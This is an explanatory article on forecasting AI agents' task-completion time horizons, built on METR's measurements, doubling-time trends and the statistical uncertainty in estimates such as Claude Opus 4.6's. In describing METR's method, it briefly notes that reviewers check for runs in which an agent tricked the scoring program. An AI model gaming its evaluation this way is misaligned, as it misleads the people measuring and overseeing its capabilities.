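# Forecasting how long a task AI agents can complete, and how uncertain those forecasts are

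## What is being forecast: the task length an AI agent can handle

An AI agent is an AI model with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that carries out a task over many steps without human help. Forecasters often ask how long a task agents will be able to complete one, two or five years from now, measuring a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to do it. The best-known measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR tests AI models on a fixed set of tasks, mostly in software, and publishes a figure for each model, which it calls the time horizon. The best models' time horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019. Some forecasters extrapolate that growth, some model its causes, and others doubt that it carries over to real work.

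### Working time, running time and work worth handing over

An AI agent's time horizon measures the length of the tasks it can finish, based on how long they take a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon, where the curve predicts success 80% of the time, is a good deal shorter. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has roughly even odds of completing a job that would take a software engineer two hours. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, largely because they write code in one go and look fewer things up.

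Someone else may use task length to mean clock time, or how long the agent runs unattended. In a later clarification on METR's website, one of the original paper's main authors warns that the time horizon is "not the length of time AIs can work independently". The two numbers can differ widely. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Rodriguez, recounts that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said in late 2025 that Claude could work on its own for more than 30 hours and had built a workplace chat app that way. In September 2025, METR researcher David Rein put the 50% horizon of then-current models at about two hours in an interview with Filan, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. These figures are compatible because thirty hours is the length of a run, with no success rate attached, and a run can be long because the agent is slow.

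Unlike task length, running time also adds up across agents. The Russian press report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) cites OpenAI's count that agent use per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 "agent workdays" a day, each being eight hours of continuous running. That is about 46 hours of agent time a day, which is possible only because researchers run several agents at once. METR does not add up task lengths this way. It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people could split them up. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before.

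An employer is likely to care about a different measure, the length of real tasks that people can profitably hand to an agent. This depends on much besides the agent. Suppose a task takes a person an hour, the agent succeeds half the time, and briefing the agent and checking its output take 20 minutes. The person then spends an average of 50 minutes per task, including 30 minutes redoing failures, and saves ten minutes. If briefing and checking take 30 minutes, the person saves nothing, even though the agent's horizon is the same. This assumes that the checker catches every failure. METR's clarification adds that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, and that an agent that needs half as many interventions may fail in more complicated ways, so that each intervention takes more labour.

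Agents' success also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026 agents working alone completed 46% of its internal research tasks that take a human two to four hours. Success was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's attempt to measure profit with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent is cheaper. In a first trial, on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. METR calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

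Most forecasts concern human working time, mainly because more data is available for it. METR's series covers models released since 2019 under one method. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam says that detailed figures on success at real tasks inside an AI company first appeared in September 2026, and argues that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do on such tasks.

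### From tasks to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, which starts with a task suite, a fixed set of tasks on which every agent is tested. The original suite, TH1.0, had 170 tasks: 66 single-step questions that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, 97 tasks of one minute to 30 hours, and seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. Among the short tasks, picking out which of four files is a shell script takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster by writing custom code for graphics chips. Every task is self-contained, and a program scores the result.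 METR's enlarged suite, TH1.1, has 228 tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports newer measurements from November 2026.

Human baselines are the measured times that skilled people took to finish each task. METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks while being timed. The original study used more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from only the successful attempts, so if one engineer takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Rein explains that a few very slow people would otherwise dominate the figure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable baseline for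 29% of the tasks in TH1.1 and relied on an expert's figure instead.

The baseliners started each task without prior context, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors a few real issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. A manager who takes "two hours" to mean two hours of an experienced employee's work will therefore expect too much of an agent.

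The agents then attempt the same tasks. METR makes six independent runs per task (eight in the original study), each with a limit on time and on the amount of text the model may process. Every run is scored as a pass or a fail. If a task has a graded score, METR sets a passing threshold that represents human performance. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program. The calculation does not use the time the agent took.

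For each model METR now has a list of task lengths with a record of passes and fails, and it fits a logistic curve to them:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the predicted probability that the agent completes a task, and t is the task's length in human time. Fitting the model gives h, the agent's 50% horizon, and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is σ(0), or one half, which is why h is called the 50% horizon.

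For example, a hypothetical model might have an h of two hours and a β of 0.7. With base-2 logarithms, each doubling of task length then lowers the quantity inside σ by 0.7.

| Human time for the task (t) | log h − log t | Predicted success (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3 | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 2 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 4 hours | −1 | 33% |
| 8 hours | −2 | 20% |

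This model's 80% horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. In the original study, the actual gap between the two horizons was four- to sixfold. With a β of 2, the success rate would fall much faster, from 88% on one-hour tasks to 12% on four-hour tasks.

The 50% success rate is an average over different tasks, so an agent may do much better or worse on a particular task. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

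The formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for the agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, dropped that assumption and refitted METR's data with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better than the standard one. They found that difficulty for AI models hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rises steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists values of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, so the best models between those dates were mostly in the flat part of the curve. Some of the growth in that period may have been easier to achieve than it looks on the chart.

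### From curves to a trend

METR then plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time, which is how long the best horizon takes to double. If the best model of January 2024 had a horizon of 30 minutes and the best model of January 2026 had a horizon of eight hours, the horizon would have grown sixteenfold. That is four doublings in 24 months, so the doubling time would be six months. With base-2 logarithms, the slope is the number of doublings per year, which is two in this example, and the doubling time in years is one divided by the slope.

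If the task horizon doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/D) per year. That factor is 2 for a doubling time of 12 months, 3.3 for seven months, and 8 for four months. The 207-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025 gives a factor of about 3.4. Modest differences in doubling time compound quickly. Starting from eight hours, the horizon after two years would be about 86 hours (two working weeks) if the doubling time is seven months, and 512 hours (three working months) if it is four.

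### Measurement intervals and forecast intervals

Two kinds of range appear beside these numbers, and they are easy to confuse. One, the measurement interval, is the range of values for a model's horizon that is compatible with its test results. METR computes it by bootstrapping. It resamples task families, tasks and runs from its data thousands of times, refits the curve each time, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the resulting horizon estimates. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

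The trend is less uncertain than such wide intervals suggest, because the errors are shared across models. If the suite happens to contain tasks that are easy for AI models, every model's horizon comes out too high, and the trend line moves up without changing slope. If all horizons were too high by a factor of two, the trend would reach any given length one doubling time later. A factor of ten would delay it by 3.3 doublings, or just under two years at seven months each. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, also found the trend less sensitive than the intervals. METR's bootstrap treats the human times as exact. Allowing for their uncertainty widened the intervals by 14% but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation. The reanalysis could not test whether stronger baseliners had taken the harder tasks,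 which could bend the trend line.

A forecast interval is the range within which a forecaster expects a future value to fall with a stated probability. It has to allow for error in today's values and in the slope of the trend, and for the chance that the trend speeds up or breaks. If the forecast is about a figure that METR will publish, the interval also has to allow for error in that future measurement. More tasks and more runs would narrow the measurement interval for an existing model but do little to show whether growth in 2028 will resemble growth in 2025.

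The shaded band around an extended trend line often leaves out some of the forecast's uncertainty. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an economic study of coding agents, extends METR's trend to estimate when agents will handle tasks of 8, 40, 167 and 2,000 hours, and draws bands by resampling the models 10,000 times. According to the paper, the bands show variation across the selected models but not the uncertainty in METR's sample of tasks, and the dates hold only if the trend continues. A forecaster who doubts that it will continue needs a wider range.

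### Who uses the forecasts

Governments encounter these figures through the International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries back. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by three of the report's writers, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, cites the rise of the 50% horizon from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025 as one reason to update policymakers before the next annual edition. Many AI developers have committed to choosing their safeguards according to measured capabilities, and METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that developers regard the automation of AI research as a capability to watch and prepare for. A forecast of when agents can finish month-long research projects can help developers judge how early those safeguards must be ready.

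The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called METR's suite "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Witkin rejects that judgement in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the tasks are too contrived, and the sample of human baseliners too small and biased, to reveal much about such systems. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR's chart has also helped to stir advocacy for slowing AI development, and they presume that it has persuaded many people of AI's future investment returns. *The Customer Is the Builder* examines when firms will build software with agents instead of buying it, but does not use the trend line to predict this, arguing that the line cannot show when buyers will leave their vendors.

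## METR's straight-line forecast from six years of models

Most forecasts of task length build on a paper that METR published in March 2025. Kwa and colleagues tested 12 models, each among the best available when it came out, on the 170 tasks of TH1.0. The oldest, GPT-2 from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. The newest, OpenAI's o3, which the team added when it revised the paper, had a horizon of 110 minutes. That increase is almost 12 doublings in a little over six years, or roughly one every six months. The straight line through all 12 models gives a slightly longer doubling time of 207 days (about seven months), with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

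The early part of that line is based on much weaker evidence than the late part. GPT-2 cannot take in enough text to attempt the longer tasks, so the team entered zeros for it. GPT-3 attempted them and failed them all. Almost all the paper's evidence on models before GPT-4 therefore comes from the 66 single-step questions. In a later clarification, METR concedes that these questions are of lower quality than some easy public benchmarks, and that the error bars would be very wide without them. As a check, the team fitted a line to the models of 2023 to 2025 using only the longer tasks, and extended it backwards. This line matched the older models' values reasonably well, though its growth rate was about 20% faster than the six-year line's.

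### A month of work by about 2029

To turn the line into a forecast, Kwa and colleagues asked when the 50% horizon would reach one working month, which they count as 167 hours. They chose a month partly because new employees often take about that long to become useful, so an agent with a one-month horizon might learn how a company works as a new employee does. They also cite the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who argued in 2023 that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people, when those people have a month for each task, would be better than humans at writing large applications and founding companies.

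Going from a horizon of 110 minutes to one of 167 hours takes 6.5 doublings, or 3.7 years at 207 days per doubling. Counting from o3's release in April 2025, models would reach 167 hours at the end of 2028. The paper's central estimate is about half a year later, in mid-2029, because the team extrapolated from the fitted line, and o3 lies above it. Their 80% interval runs from mid-2028 to mid-2030. The original version, which did not include o3, had a central estimate of late 2029 and an interval from late 2028 to early 2031.

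Kwa and colleagues got these intervals by simulation. They took one source of error at a time, altered the data at random 10,000 times, and recorded the date that came out each time. They included five sources:

- The choice of tasks, which they redrew at random.
- Luck in individual runs.
- The choice of models, of which there were only 12.
- The settings of the analysis. They tried ten combinations, varying how much weight a group of similar tasks gets and how strongly the curve-fitting penalises extreme values.
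- Errors in the human times. They multiplied each task's length by a random factor, drawn from the spread they had seen among real baseliners.

The tasks and the runs contributed most of the spread. Random errors in the human times hardly mattered, because they mostly cancel out over many tasks. The analysis combining all five sources of uncertainty found a doubling time much longer than eight months improbable, so the interval for the date is only about two years wide.

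That two-year interval covers uncertainty about the past trend. The simulation leaves out the possibilities that growth speeds up or slows down and that agents do worse on real work than on METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues say these possibilities account for most of their uncertainty. The interval is therefore too narrow to use as a forecast.

METR made one attempt to measure the gap between its tasks and real work. It listed 16 properties that tend to make real tasks harder, such as a changing environment, a limited resource or a mistake that can't be undone, and gave each of the longer tasks one messiness point for every property it had. The average was 3.2 points out of 16. For each extra point, the agents' success rate was about eight percentage points lower than the task's length alone would predict. But agents improved just as fast on the messier tasks. On tasks of under an hour, success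 rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half. If that pattern holds generally, agents have shorter time horizons on messy work but the same doubling time, so the forecast date is later by a fixed amount. However, no task in the suite scored above 8, and METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so the suite can't show whether the pattern holds for work that messy.

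### The doubling time depends on the first year

A straight line has only one slope, so the forecast depends a good deal on which models the line is fitted to. When METR (2026) switched to the enlarged suite, TH1.1, in January 2026, it published doubling times for three starting years on both the old and new suites. The last two columns below are calculated from the TH1.1 figures. Claude Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on TH1.1, five doublings short of a working month.

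| Models released since | Doubling time, TH1.0 | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Growth per year, TH1.1 | One-month horizon, counting from Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold | mid-2028 |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | February 2027 |

The rows differ only in the year their data starts, and that alone moves the forecast date by almost a year and a half. This shift is most of the width of the interval that Kwa and colleagues got from all their simulated errors together.

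Changing the task suite also made the line steeper. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered another 53, mostly to fix confusing instructions or faulty scoring. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated 14 models. The estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for two newer models rose, by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5. Over the 32 months between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the estimates doubled 5.7 times on the old suite and 6.5 times on the new one.

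METR points out that the new doubling time since 2023, 131 days, falls within the old interval of 129 to 211 days, though only barely. METR adds that this comparison is too generous, because the interval estimates how far the result might move with an entirely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks in TH1.1 were already in TH1.0. It attributes the change to having no strict rule for selecting tasks, so the added tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the originals. The six-year figure stayed at 196 days partly because METR could not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and reused their old values.

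### The apparent break in 2024

Kwa and colleagues had already noticed that recent models were above the long-run trend line. They estimated a 0.6% probability that o3 would land so far above it by chance, and a line fitted only to the 2024 models gave a doubling time of 143 days. But the team said it had little confidence in that line because only six or seven leading models, depending on the version of the paper, had come out since the start of 2024.

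A year later the forum post *METR Time Horizons* took the TH1.1 results as confirmation. It estimated that horizons had grown about threefold a year before 2024 and were now growing about tenfold a year. The post suggests that the cause was reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts at tasks. Developers could increase their spending on this very quickly because they had started from so little, and the post therefore expects growth to return to its old pace in 2026 or 2027. (A later section discusses how far the causes of progress can support a forecast.) Even a temporary speedup would have a lasting effect. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven would make horizons about ten times longer, and later growth would continue from that higher level.

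One reader of the post noticed that, unlike the 50% horizons, the 80% horizons seem to stagnate after GPT-4, rise steeply, and then return to their earlier slope after o3. If that is right, some of the recent growth in the 50% horizon may be measurement noise.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the most careful test of the break so far. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, examined four measures: the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon on TH1.1; the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score per model; an index it built from several sets of mathematics problems; and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

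Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line, meaning no acceleration. Another used two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. The other six bent upwards, and one of them reached infinity at a finite date.

A more flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better, so Epoch AI backtested the curves, comparing their predictions for models they hadn't been fitted to. It first fitted each curve to the earliest four or five models and measured its prediction errors for later ones. Then it added the next model and repeated the process until the data ran out. It had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. It also repeated the comparison with observations left out, to check whether the result depended on a single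 model, and prepared the data in four different ways, in case a run of frequent releases looked like faster progress.

The single straight line fit worse than an alternative on three of the four measures, including METR's, and the pair of lines fit best across those three. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that this may be because the benchmark gives a model five attempts and no tools, conditions developers have not been training their models for. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a break.

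The result is much stronger evidence for a break in the trend than for the size of that break. Several other curves fit each measure nearly as well, so Epoch AI declines to name a growth rate. Those curves make very different predictions for the years ahead, as a later section shows. It is also unclear what "reasoning" stands for in the comparison, because within a few months developers began to train models with more reinforcement learning, give them more computing power while they answer, and have them write out their reasoning. The three measures that sped up also rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best, so growth in task length may have been slower in other kinds of work.

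### How far wrong measurements can bend the line

The main argument for trusting the straight line is that it covers such a large range. The time horizon doubled about 13 times between GPT-2, at two seconds, and Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes. If the last value is too high by a factor of two, the true number of doublings is about 12, and the doubling time is off by about 8%. METR's clarification makes the same point about the low end of the range, where changing GPT-2's horizon from half a second to three seconds hardly affects the slope.

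An error in the trend's level has little effect on a long-range forecast, since a factor of two shifts the date by only one doubling time. An error in the slope matters far more. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a month-long horizon is 4.8 years away, and a doubling time twice as long would add another 4.8 years. A method that measures the slope well therefore suits long-range forecasting even if it measures the level badly.

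The argument is weaker over shorter periods. On TH1.1, GPT-4o had a horizon of five minutes in May 2024, and Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is six doublings longer. Over that period, the same factor-of-two error is one doubling in six.

Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, has given a reason to expect such an error, which is that most of the long tasks have no human baseline. In TH1.1, METR has measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and uses estimates for the other 26. GPT-4o's horizon depends on short tasks, which METR has mostly timed, while Claude Opus 4.5's depends much more on long ones. If the estimators tend to overestimate the time long tasks take, the recent horizons are too high, the older ones are unaffected, and the line is too steep. More runs would not correct this, and the simulation by Kwa and colleagues could not have caught it because it gave each task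 its own independent error.

Something similar did happen when the team applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems from public software projects. The benchmark's annotators had sorted the problems by how long they would take an engineer who knew the code a little. The team hired people to do four of the problems marked as taking under 15 minutes, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Because the estimates for easy problems were far too short, so were the horizons calculated for weak models. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified and more than six minutes on METR's own tasks, whereas o1's horizon was slightly longer on SWE-bench Verified than on METR's tasks. From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon doubled 2.6 times on METR's tasks and almost six times on SWE-bench Verified. The doubling time on SWE-bench Verified was about 70 days,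 half of what METR's tasks gave for the models of 2024.

A bias in the long tasks probably doesn't explain the whole acceleration since 2024. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 are 18 months apart, and the horizon doubled six times between them, or once every 93 days. If Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is twice as long as it should be, the doubling time becomes 112 days. For the doubling time to return to 196 days, the horizon would have to be about nine times too long. The SWE-bench annotators did make errors of roughly that size on the easiest problems. Their estimates were about right on the two problems of one to four hours that the team checked, though two problems are a small sample. Stronger evidence comes from the ECI and the mathematics index, which also sped up. Neither uses human working times, so errors in the length of METR's tasks can't have caused their acceleration. Cunningham's objection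 is a good reason to distrust the figure of 89 days, but a much weaker reason to doubt that growth sped up at all.

### How the 2025 forecast has held up

The date that Kwa and colleagues forecast is still ahead, but their line also implies a horizon for every earlier month. Traced back from a month-long horizon in mid-2029, it gives about two hours for a leading model released in late November 2025. METR measured 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out then, and two hours is just inside the measurement interval. For February 2026 the line gives about two and a half hours, but METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, which the line doesn't reach until some 15 months later. Lee warns that the interval for this model, 5 to 66 hours, is wide enough for the latest burst of growth to be a statistical artifact, though even its lower end is twice what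 the line implies.

According to METR's clarification, the paper did well on the two numbers that mattered most, the slope of the long-run trend and the date of around 2030 for a month-long horizon. That view is defensible for the slope since 2019, because METR got nearly the same figure from the new suite. The paper was also right that growth would stay at least exponential, which was far from obvious with 12 data points. But the long-run trend was too slow as a forecast of the following year. The clarification puts growth in the nine months after publication at about sixfold, while a doubling time of 207 days would have given 2.5-fold.

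The faster trend line was more accurate. If the horizon had doubled every 143 days from o3 onwards, it would have reached nearly eight hours by February 2026, well inside the interval for Claude Opus 4.6. In the original version of their paper, Kwa and colleagues reported that under this trend, about half the probability for a month-long horizon fell in 2027 and early 2028. They kept this forecast separate from the headline interval, which was defensible because only six models supported it. But a forecaster who thought in March 2025 that either trend might continue needed a range from about 2027 to 2031, roughly twice as wide as the range most readers took away.

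Growth may have sped up again since. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for nearly three months and estimated that the company's rate of improvement on well-defined tasks in October 2026 was about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. That earlier period was already the fast part of METR's chart. The task suite used to produce the chart can no longer measure growth at this pace. METR's progress report for February (2026) describes even TH1.1 as nearly saturated, and the title of Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 update describes the models' abilities as both rapidly improving and harder to measure.

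## Claude Opus 4.6: how uncertain a single measurement is

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and METR estimated its 50% horizon at twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which was only two months older. According to Lee, this result did a lot to create the impression that AI progress was accelerating. Since a correction in March, METR has put the horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. Cotra, who works at METR, reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. In a March 2026 note, METR examined how much the estimate changes under different analysis choices, most of which shorten the horizon.

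### What the interval covers

METR gets the interval from its usual bootstrap, which resamples task families, then tasks within them, then attempts. The suite's roughly 230 tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks. Each resample picks that many families at random and can pick the same one more than once, so it typically leaves out more than a third of them.

Families come first because a model that can solve one task in a family can probably solve several, so 16 tasks from one family contain less information than 16 unrelated ones. The fit therefore gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 16 counts as much as four separate tasks.

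METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of error in its horizon estimates. Its intervals often extend about a factor of two in each direction, but the interval for Opus 4.6 extends a factor of 2.3 downwards and 5.5 upwards. The upper side is wider because METR needs tasks that a model fails to put an upper limit on its ability, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. No task is longer than 30 hours, and The Decoder reports that only five take 16 hours or more. If a random draw of tasks leaves out a few long ones that the model failed, the fitted curve may not reach 50% until well beyond 30 hours, where there are no data. Joel Becker, a METR researcher, told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours.

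Adding more long tasks narrows the interval. When METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But the upper end for Opus 4.6, which arrived a month later, was 5.5 times its estimate, a higher ratio than Opus 4.5 had before the suite was enlarged.

The bootstrap also redraws only from tasks that METR already has, and it keeps the task lengths, the kind of curve and the software that runs the agents fixed. METR changed that software in January and tested five models under both systems on the old tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes under the old system and 164 under the new one, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 289 minutes to 270. Some of that difference is due to luck in individual runs.

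The table shows how Opus 4.6's 50% horizon shifts when METR changes the analysis. The values marked "about" are partly calculated from percentages in the March note, and the value before the correction comes from Becker.

| Analysis | 50% horizon | Difference from 11 h 59 min |
|---|---|---|
| Before METR's correction of March 2026 | about 14.5 h | +21% |
| Perfect scores on all tasks under 15 minutes | 9 h | −25% |
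| One slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min | −30% |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | −40% |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | about 10 to 11 h | −10 to −15% |
| Correction for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min | −36% |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min | −55% |

### How a better score can shorten the horizon

The estimate of 14.5 hours contained a mistake. METR's curve-fitting program penalized steep curves, a form of regularization, so the fitted success rates fell too gradually with task length. METR made the penalty negligible on March 3, 2026, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

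An experiment in the March note shows why the slope matters so much. METR altered Opus 4.6's record so that the model passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. This made the record strictly better, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

This happens because the program chooses the curve that makes the observed passes and failures most probable. Each failure adds a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the curve gave it. A failure with a predicted probability of 50% adds 0.7 points, and one with a predicted probability of 1 in 1,000 adds 6.9. Strong models occasionally fail tasks that take a person a minute. A steep curve makes such failures almost impossible, so the penalty for them is large and the program chooses a gentler curve. The gentler curve also falls more slowly among the long tasks, where there is little data to correct it, so it reaches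 50% at a longer task length.

The two horizons METR reports for each version of the record are enough to reconstruct its curve approximately. For a one-minute task, the curve for the real record predicts about 20 failures in 1,000 attempts, and the curve for the altered record predicts about 2. The curves cross between five and six hours, where both predict roughly 60% success. For longer tasks the real record's curve is higher, and at 30 hours it predicts 37% success, against 24% for the altered record's. Only Opus 4.6 showed a large fall in this experiment, probably because its horizon is closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

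With perfect scores on the short tasks, the 80% horizon moves the other way, almost doubling from about 1 hour 10 minutes to over two hours. METR's published figures therefore probably exaggerate the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, which is tenfold with the real scores and only about fourfold with the altered ones. The two horizons are also not independent. The standard curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a model that improves on hard tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon, as METR (2026) warned in its January clarification.

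METR tried 11 other ways of fitting the data, including curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and methods that assume no particular shape. For Opus 4.6, the estimates from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. METR then left out one task family at a time and checked how well each method predicted the missing results. The usual logistic curve, with a single slope for all models, predicted best. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently adds more noise than information. In Nguyen and Fithian's own analysis, the shared slope also beat METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. The shared-slope estimate of 8 hours 20 minutes is therefore better supported than the standard method's 12 hours, given the same tasks and human times.

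### Public tasks and uncertain human times

About 15% of the tasks are public, so developers could have trained their models on them, deliberately or by accident. Leaving these tasks out usually changes a model's 50% horizon by 5 to 10%, sometimes upwards. For Opus 4.6, it lowers the horizon by 40%. Almost all of that drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. All five RE-Bench tasks in the suite are public. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts, and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%.

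Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized the RE-Bench problems. Opus 4.6 is also good at other optimization tasks. METR therefore thinks the scores are genuine. If so, 7 hours 11 minutes is no more accurate than 12 hours, but the difference shows how much the estimate depends on a handful of tasks. A suite with fewer optimization problems could easily have given Opus 4.6 a horizon of seven hours.

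Errors in the human times are harder to assess. METR compared repeated attempts at the same tasks and estimated that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of three of the task's true length. Averaging four attempts reduces that factor to about 1.6. Where METR relied on an expert's or researcher's estimate, 80% are within a factor of four, and there are no repeated attempts to average. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which uses METR's task lengths as data, includes only 96 of the 162 tasks from the suite's two sets of longer problems, because the lengths of the other 66 don't come from human baselines.

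Random errors of this kind largely cancel out in the middle of the range, but not at the top. Suppose several tasks each truly take 8 hours, but their recorded lengths vary from 4 to 20 hours. The task recorded at 20 hours becomes one of the longest in the suite, and a model that solves it gets credit for 20 hours of work. The longest recorded times are therefore probably too high on average. METR found that this made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, presumably because older models rarely solved such long tasks.

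METR can't remove the noise from the data, so it estimated the noise's effect by adding more. Using a method called SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"), it created 200 noisier copies of the data at each of several noise levels and calculated the horizon for each copy. It then fitted a curve of horizon against noise and extended it back to zero noise. The result implies that adding as much noise as the data already contain lengthens Opus 4.6's horizon by 57% on average. Dividing 11 hours 59 minutes by 1.57 gives the corrected value of 7 hours 38 minutes.

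That correction is very uncertain. In 95% of simulations with the same amount of added noise, the effect ranged from no change to a 150% increase, and METR can't rule out any reduction between 0 and 60%. As a simpler check, METR capped task lengths at eight hours. Recent models' horizons fell by only 10 to 15%, and Opus 4.6's stayed well above eight hours, so extreme overestimates of the longest tasks can't be the main reason for its high value. However, the cap doesn't correct overestimates below eight hours, such as a task recorded at six hours that really takes two.

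The corrections in the table overlap, so their percentages can't be added together. After the noise correction, the horizon from the shared-slope curve falls by only 6%, and four curves give values between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. On the private tasks alone, the same four curves give between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes. METR concludes that reasonable choices generally stay inside the published interval. Each single change does, but two of these combinations fall slightly below its lower end.

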